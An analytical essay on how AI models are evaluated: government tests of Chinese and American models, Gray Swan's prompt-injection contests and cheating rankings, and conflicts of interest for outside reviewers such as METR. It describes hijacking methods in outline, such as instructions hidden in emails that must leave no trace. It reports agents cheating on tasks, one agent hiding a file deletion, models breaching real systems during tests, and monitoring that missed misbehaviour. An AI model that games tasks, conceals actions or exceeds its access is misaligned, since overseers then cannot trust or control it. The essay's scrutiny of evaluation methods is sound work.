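GPT-5 mini was a sensible cost reference for V3.1, because someone who wants that level of performance as cheaply as possible should compare V3.1 with the cheapest model at that level. But one cheaper American model doesn't justify NIST's plural, "comparable U.S. models". For V4 Pro, CAISI's stated rule excluded every American model that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with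 results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The rule removed the expensive American models that V4 Pro would have beaten most easily on price, and CAISI still published a result in DeepSeek's favour.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the kind of work. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, about a fifth as much for stored input, and somewhat less for output. If a job takes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of new input and 50,000 of output, V4 Pro costs about 35 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 30. If the job also involves rereading five million stored tokens, as a long agent task might, V4 Pro costs 42 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 68. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its comparison leaves out the cost of failures.

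Hartford's strongest point is that people who use DeepSeek's app send their data to China, but people who run the downloaded model on their own machines do not. NIST's announcement did not make this distinction when it cited a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads alongside warnings about national security. Hartford adds that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying.

Running a model locally doesn't remove every risk, however. An agent that obeys a malicious email can leak passwords wherever its weights came from, so the hijacking result matters to people who host the model themselves. CAISI points out in its GLM-5.2 assessment that users can also strip out the model's refusals. That is a drawback of open models from any country, and applies to gpt-oss as much as to DeepSeek.

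### Downloaded weights against finished services

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran its security and misuse tests on GPT-5.5 and three Claude models in their public form, with system-level safeguards on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards. It didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, and warned that those might give different results, especially on security.

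For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, because filters can block hacking tasks and lower the score. Both settings are defensible, but each favoured the American models in the test where it was used, and the public can't buy the version tested for capability. Because the capability and safety scores come from different configurations, they don't show that any one American product is both that capable and that safe.

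Filters can have a large effect on the results. Suppose 40% of attacks would succeed against an American model without filters, and the same share against a Chinese model. If the American company's filters stop four-fifths of those attacks, CAISI's comparison would show a success rate of 8% against the American model and 40% against the Chinese one, a fivefold gap between two equally robust models.

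As with Cisco's test of R1, the comparison is useful to a company choosing between a hosted American model and its own unfiltered copy of a Chinese one. Judging how carefully each developer trained its model would require running both models without filters, or with the same ones. A customer choosing between two hosted services needs a test of both services. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai told the press it had trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks and had added screening of risky requests, along with monitoring. A test of the downloaded weights would capture the training but could miss the screening and monitoring.

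Even the bare-weights test understates how much open models could help criminals, who can remove the refusals first. CAISI therefore describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

The same question applies to the September 2025 figures. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI tested locally run weights rather than the vendors' services. That can be true of DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. Some of the twelvefold hijacking gap may therefore come from protections around the American models.

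### Fixed and adaptive attacks on GLM-5.2

CAISI's hijacking test puts an agent in a simulated office and hides malicious instructions among its emails, calendar entries and documents. The fixed part of the GLM-5.2 test used 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious goals and three hiding places. For each model and each pairing of goal and hiding place, CAISI found the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured it on another. This is fairer than replaying attacks that worked on one company's model, because every model faces the attacks that work best against it, out of the same 31. Using separate scenarios also avoids the luck of picking the best of many results, which inflated scores on Chatbot Arena.

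None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. If CAISI had stopped there, it could have reported a perfect score for a Chinese model. It then used an automated system that wrote new attacks and revised them against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the American models. So how secure GLM-5.2 appeared depended on the type of attack.

The adaptive result is the better guide to real risk, because a developer can train a model to resist published attacks, and an attacker with a serious goal will write new ones. But the adaptive test is narrower. CAISI ran it five times per model on a single combination of malicious goal and hiding place, while the fixed test covered twelve combinations. The adaptive test proves that GLM-5.2 can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the model would fail across the range of tasks in an office. CAISI plotted the attacks'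 success rate after each new attempt, so readers can compare the models at any number of attempts.

GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking depended partly on how the request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved writing working exploits, with no stated bad intention, it never refused.

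These results are also evidence about CAISI's impartiality. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones, but ten months later it published a partly favourable verdict on another Chinese company. It has also published embarrassing findings about American models, such as the cases in which GPT-5 looked up answers online during a hacking test.

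### What a second government found

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. It found that these open models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, so the two institutes roughly agree. UK AISI works closely with CAISI but has less reason to want American companies to win. Its tests don't cover CAISI's claims about general ability, price or hijacking.

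UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. The institutes said their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was based on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than other models' scores.

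The size of the ExploitBench gap is harder to check. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2% and the average of the top American models as 76.2%, but those models are unnamed. In the GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the highest score, 57.2%. Kimi K3 would be 25 points behind that model, instead of 44. GLM-5.2's own score also rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two publications, which suggests that the settings had changed. Kimi K3 scores lower in either comparison, but nobody outside the two institutes can tell by how much without knowing which models it was compared with.

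## Gray Swan's public attack contests and its ranking of AI agents

In their own tests, the American and British institutes decided how hard to attack each model. Both have also supported public contests in which outsiders decide this. Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, has run such contests since September 2024 on a platform called Arena, which is separate from Chatbot Arena.

The organisers write a set of scenarios, each with an agent, a simulated task and a harmful action the agent should not take. Participants pick a scenario and a model and try to make the agent take that action. The site hides the models' names behind aliases, much as Chatbot Arena does. When an attack seems to have worked, the participant submits it for judging. The organisers count each confirmed success as a break, and breaks earn prize money. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale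 Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests to help security tests keep up with new attacks.

### Two contests in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and UK AISI, describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a follow-up contest in late 2025 that was limited to indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack Brave used on Comet. In nearly all of the follow-up's scenarios, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to the user.

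| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the model rankings |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Breaks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Breaks per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Sponsors | UK AISI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | UK AISI and AI developers |

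In the spring contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. In the follow-up, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

The two papers' reported rates are not comparable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7%, well above the 3.4% in the table, apparently because it divides breaks by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. The rates per attempt are almost the same in both papers, so comparing the 12.7% with the follow-up's 0.5% to 8.5% would wrongly suggest that agents had become much safer within a year.

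The no-trace rule also widened the gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the final answer. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% passed that check, so its official rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus, but its official rate was 17 times as high. Requiring concealment is reasonable because a user who can see what went wrong may be able to undo it, but the smaller ratio is more relevant to a company concerned mainly about the action itself.

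### How attackers' choices affect the ranking

This design removes the main problem with OpenAI's test of Claude, which reused attacks that people had found on OpenAI's own models. No developer picks the attacks here, and participants can adapt them to every target. Hiding the models' names also prevents participants from singling out a company they dislike. In the follow-up, each participant saw a different set of aliases, so no model drew extra attacks by always appearing at the top of the list.

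However, participants still choose where to spend their effort, and after a few tries they can tell which alias is easy to break. The spring contest's prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being first to break a target. A prize for total breaks makes weak models more attractive. At the follow-up's rates, one break took about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Opus 4.5. A prize for the first break instead draws people to models that nobody has broken.

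Gemini 2.5 Pro was broken in about 1,670 of 19,600 attempts, and Opus 4.5 in about 60 of 12,000. A ranking by breaks alone would make Gemini look 28 times as weak as Opus, compared with 17 times per attempt. Dividing by attempts is necessary, but it doesn't correct for differences in attackers' skill. If skilled attackers succeed in 5% of their attempts on either of two equally robust models, and beginners in 1%, the model that receives a larger share of its attempts from skilled attackers will look weaker.

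| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by skilled attackers | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts by beginners | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Breaks | 260 | 90 |
| Breaks per attempt | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Model X looks weaker because it has almost three times as many total breaks as the other model and 1.4 times as many breaks per attempt. Comparing the models within each group of attackers would show that they are equally weak.

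Attackers' skill matters because a few people have a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four people had contributed every attack in four of those families. If one of them had ignored a model, that model would have looked stronger. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the pool of capable attackers has shrunk as the work has become more technical (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

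Timing can distort the results too. OpenAI's o3 entered the spring contest late, when participants had been practising for weeks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. This would have disadvantaged OpenAI, which had helped to pay for the contest as a sponsor.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven effort by attackers doesn't explain the follow-up's ranking, since most models faced 130 to 160 attackers and the number of attackers wasn't clearly related to the success rate. Their replay experiment, which ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model (slightly fewer for models that can't read images), is stronger evidence. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. If Opus had looked strong only because people put less effort into attacking it,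 attacks developed on other models should have worked on it far more often.

The bottom of the ranking is less certain. In the replay, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and was no longer last. The replay is also biased, because people found most of its attacks on weak models, and a model is especially vulnerable to attacks found on it. Without the scenarios in which the agent operated a computer screen, Gemini would still have come last in the contest, but by much less. Its failure rate was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% in scenarios with other tools.

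### Sponsors and the attack data

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched Arena with its largest contest yet. The contest offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn lists the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection entered its own model, Beam, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has guardrails, so the results may not apply to the same models without them.

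Developers have helped to design the tests as well as paying for prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios for the late-2025 contest, and 17 of the 31 people who wrote the paper about it worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A developer in that position could favour tasks that its own model handles well, but the results show little sign of this. Amazon's and Meta's models were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT models, despite their makers' involvement. Grok 4 resisted the replayed attacks about as well as the GPT models, though the paper doesn't list xAI among the companies that helped with the design.

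Unequal access to the attack data after the contest is a bigger concern. Gray Swan gives each partner laboratory all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gives UK AISI and CAISI the full set. The public gets the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that failed against every closed model. As a partner, OpenAI can therefore study successful attacks on DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open-weight models. Neither Chinese company is named as a partner, and according to the paper, outsiders get only the public sample and, on request, a test against the full set.

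So a sponsor could train on one round's attacks before the next. Gray Swan shares the data "to support robustness research", which would ordinarily include training models to resist the attacks, and Reflection says it wants its sponsorship to "promote improvements to future models and safeguards". The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August, which left time for such training. None of this establishes that any particular laboratory has trained on the data.

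Such training would help users by making agents harder to hijack. It would also make the next ranking less fair, because partners would have trained their models on attacks that other developers had never seen. Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each round, which prevents models from memorising the tasks. But one family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording, so training against it would probably help in new scenarios too. Gray Swan could remove much of the advantage by sending all developers, sponsors or not, the attacks on their own models at the same time.

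The same problem could affect government tests. CAISI helped design the analysis of the late-2025 contest and plans to use the data to improve its security measurements. If it reused those attacks to compare American and Chinese models, the American partners could have trained against them beforehand. CAISI's fixed test of GLM-5.2 avoided this problem by using publicly available attacks.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

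Gray Swan began publishing its own rankings on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and the one that attracted most attention measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with nobody attacking them. Cheating here means exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the 20 models' results:

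| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios share 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Five runs of each scenario would make 125 runs per model, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single run. But 4.1% is not a whole number of runs out of 125, so some scenarios must have had a different number of runs. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario is 4% of the total.

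Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but says nothing about situations that Gray Swan didn't write. Suppose a model always cheats in 4% of all the tasks it might meet and never in the rest. The chance that a random set of 25 scenarios contains none of those tasks is

$$0.96^{25}\approx 36\%.$$

The model would score 0% with a probability of about 36%, 4% with a probability of about 38%, and 8% or more with a probability of about 26%. The same model could therefore score anywhere in the range that separates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, and extra runs of the same scenarios wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Scenarios that share an environment may also resemble one another, in which case they provide less information than 25 unrelated ones.

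The published margins are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5, which tied with Fable at 4.1%, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but they clearly cheated less often than the bottom two. Even if a model either always cheated in a given scenario or never did, the margin around Grok 4.7's rate would be about 20 points either way, so its rate would still be at least 31%, far above the leaders'. The 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too small to rank those two without comparing them scenario by scenario.

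Judging a developer by one model is also risky. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, and Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

What counts as cheating is partly a matter of judgement. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as cheating, but some people would call the deletion careless. Cheating can also go undetected. NIST cautions that its own counts reflect what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model", and UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. If Gray Swan's checks also miss some cases, a model that hides its shortcuts well will look more honest than it is.

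The order is quite different for resistance to prompt injection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, puts two new Gemini models first. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% and 2.5% for the two Gemini models, 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

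### Gray Swan's customers and its safeguards

Gray Swan ranks companies that also do business with it. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release and runs private contests for developers under nondisclosure agreements, Kahn reports. It is also producing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and now its chief scientist, was joining OpenAI's board. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating ranking.

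Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and keeps editorial control over the results, according to InternetUA. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes free data for each model and environment, according to Faisal. On its site, the company lists corrections and updates in a changelog, invites readers to report errors, and says it keeps test items private.

The rankings don't appear to favour Gray Swan's customers. Google sponsors the contests and pays for testing, yet one of its models had the worst cheating rate among those reported. Nvidia's Nemotron did worst both in the prompt-injection ranking and in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, where 11.4% of attempts on it succeeded. A smaller bias could still exist, and the public data would help outsiders look for one, though they can't check the private scenarios.

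Gray Swan pays for the tracker itself but still isn't independent of its sponsors, because it says that the attacks it tests with come from its public contests. Developers fund many of the prizes in those contests and have received attack data from them. If the tracker reuses attacks that a sponsor already has, that sponsor has test items that are secret from the public and rival developers. Gray Swan could prevent this by using only attacks that it has never shared, and it could state publicly that it does so.

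Gray Swan may also have its own product in the ranking. On 2 December, the day after the launch, it added prompt-injection results for an entry labelled "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". The label suggests a version of Nvidia's model with Gray Swan's protection added. If so, the ordinary Nemotron's 94.3% result also helps Gray Swan advertise that protection, much as Cisco's test of R1 helped Cisco advertise its guardrails. In that case, buyers should treat the protected version's score as a vendor's test of its own product.

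## Outside reviewers hired by the laboratories they review

Gray Swan attacks its sponsors' models from outside. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside reviewers work inside the company. Reviewers with that access could answer open questions from earlier cases, such as whether OpenAI used FrontierMath's answers while developing o3, or whether a sponsor has trained on Gray Swan's attacks. But the company under review usually chooses the reviewers and controls what they see, and it sometimes pays them.

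### Money, access, method and publication

Money is the easiest kind of dependence on a company to see, but a reviewer that removes it may still depend on the company in other ways. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. However, it uses large amounts of free model access that it would otherwise have to buy.

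Even a reviewer funded by donations needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

Reviewers also differ in how freely they choose their methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer reached its conclusions from assessments that test the same claims by other means. The first kind can be rigorous, but the developer has already chosen the questions. If the developer overlooked a danger, a reviewer who follows its reasoning may overlook it too.

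A company that controls publication can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose reviewers find a serious problem in 30 of 100 reviews, and the companies block 15 of those 30. Readers see 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18%, report a serious problem. If reviewers may announce that a company blocked a review, readers know that 15 are missing and that the true figure could be as high as 30%. The right to disclose a blocked review is therefore useful even when reviewers can't prevent the blocking.

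### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, the conditions cover model access, contingent pay and recusal.

Access is the first concern because a reviewer can judge only what the developer lets it test. A reviewer given a finished product with its filters on can measure how safe the product is, but can't tell how the model would behave without the filters. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models had the same problem.

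Contingent compensation is pay that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report or a final instalment that the client withholds after a critical one. Banning it removes the most obvious incentive to favour the client, but a firm that wants its contract renewed still has a subtler one. Suppose a firm charges $1 million a year, and its client renews the contract 80% of the time after a mild report but 50% of the time after a harsh one. Even though this year's fee is fixed, a harsh report costs the firm $300,000 in expected income from next year's contract.

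Recusal, in which people with a personal stake step aside, is difficult in a field where so many people know one another. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. A recusal rule therefore has to specify whether it covers possible future ties as well as present ones.

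METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are fair, and applying the auditors' standard now would exclude many of the people able to do the work. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in each report. Readers can then discount its verdicts, but they can't tell from the disclosures by how much.

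### The 2026 dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions the companies should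 meet before hosting evaluators.

The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on.

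The companies said they worried that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to observe the evaluators at work. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with reviewers. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

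These replies leave much of the Reuters account unrefuted. A new reviewer may well misunderstand a model, which is a good reason to let the company correct factual errors before publication. It is a much weaker reason to give the company a right of sign-off, which would also let it block findings that are correct but unwelcome. If Anthropic's rule for new firms applied to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator had less freedom than Amodei had promised. But Reuters' sources were anonymous, and anyone on the evaluators' side of a negotiation would have had a reason to describe the companies' demands in their strictest form.

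The fear of leaks is also reasonable. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's training method may be both its main commercial secret and the best evidence of how the model will behave. Having staff watch the evaluators would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also show the company which records interested the evaluators, and employees might speak less openly with a colleague in the room. Logging which files the evaluators open would protect many of the same secrets without having a colleague sit in on the interviews.

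Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. It can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One contract can hardly make a company as large as Accenture dependent, but the team within Accenture that holds the contract may feel dependent on it.

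### What a two-laboratory ban would do to comparisons

Reviewers who see several companies at once can notice when one company's monitoring catches what another's misses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot of this kind, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. If every company had its own reviewers, it would be hard to tell differences between the companies from differences in the reviewers' strictness.

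Suppose reviewers grade risk on a ten-point scale. Company 1's true risk is $r_1$, company 2's is $r_2$, and a reviewer of strictness $s$ adds $s$ points to every grade. If one team grades both companies, the strictness cancels:

$$(r_1+s)-(r_2+s)=r_1-r_2.$$

With separate teams, the measured gap is

$$(r_1-r_2)+(s_1-s_2).$$

If strictness varies from team to team with a standard deviation of one point, the second term has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two equally risky companies would then receive grades at least a point apart about 48% of the time. The cancellation in the first formula fails if the shared team is friendlier with one of the companies.

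The ban would also strain the supply of reviewers. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. Six METR employees are working inside Anthropic. Placing six different people in each of the pilot's four companies would take 24.

Since the proposal covers only simultaneous work, the same people could review the companies one after another, but models change within months, so the second company would face a different test from the first. It would be better for every team to also grade the same invented case file, which would not require laboratories to share secrets. The differences between those grades would roughly measure each team's strictness, and an organiser could adjust the team's grades of the real companies to account for it.

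### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 give some idea of what a reviewer can publish while depending on the company for access. They concern Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. In its section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claimed that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less severe misalignment. The section includes Claude's review of the assessment, which concerned Claude's own safety.

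On 20 October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, while the public had a redacted one. They had started before Anthropic announced its new terms and didn't have employee-like access. Under the old terms, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it.

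The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because that argument weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

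The reviewers also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since examples of missed misbehaviour could help someone evade the monitoring, but the omission also made the company look better to anyone who read only the public report.

Anthropic made no redactions. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, its feedback led to minor changes but didn't change any conclusions. The reviewer published serious criticism even though the company could have suppressed the work.

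This case can't show how a paid reviewer such as Faculty would behave, because Anthropic pays METR nothing. The overall verdict was also favourable, and a company will find it easier to tolerate a review that calls the risk low but the evidence poor than one that calls the risk high. Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic has ever blocked a review.

A review based only on a company's own report also assumes that the report is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which it was not. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts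 and found nothing else of similar severity. Staff discovered the gap because they had to hand over raw records, before METR had criticised anything. They probably would not have discovered it if METR had asked only for a written summary.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR's next reports, of 5 November, drew on much more information, including the private risk report and extensive other unpublished data that Anthropic shared. They concerned how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

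METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

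*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the private report added. Anthropic's public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The company's private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but would have been equally consistent with 1.3, and readers learned how close the estimate was to two only because someone outside the company had seen both versions.

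| | Faculty at Anthropic | METR, 20 October | METR, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What the reviewer sees | Work inside the company | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Sign-off, if its rule for new firms applies | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
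| What Anthropic removed | Not known | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

METR's October review came with weaker formal rights than the November assessment but lost no evidence, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence. Two cases don't establish a rule, but an obvious explanation is that a company has more to hide when a reviewer sees more. The deepest reviews may therefore be the ones whose conclusions outsiders have to take on trust.

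METR has also found a way to show how a company influences its wording. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's planned revisions, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could then judge whether a change corrected an error or softened a criticism, but this approach works only if the company allows METR to publish the first version.

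### Other ways to appoint and pay reviewers

Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' steps were good but "only based on their goodwill". Each of the main alternatives would take some control away from the company under review.

A government tester doesn't depend on the company it reviews for its next contract, and a legislature could give it power to demand access. The best objection is that its own superiors may want a particular answer, such as one that favours domestic developers. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Money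 from several governments might reduce the influence of any one of them. METR, for instance, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract with the European AI Office.

Under pooled funding, all developers would pay into a common fund, and ideally a regulator would assign the reviewers. The assignment probably matters more than the pooling. If reviewers' strictness follows a normal curve, a company that knows the records of five reviewers and picks the most lenient can expect one about 1.16 standard deviations more lenient than average, even if all five are honest. The same arithmetic applies to picking the best of several entries on Chatbot Arena. Random assignment reduces the expected advantage to zero.

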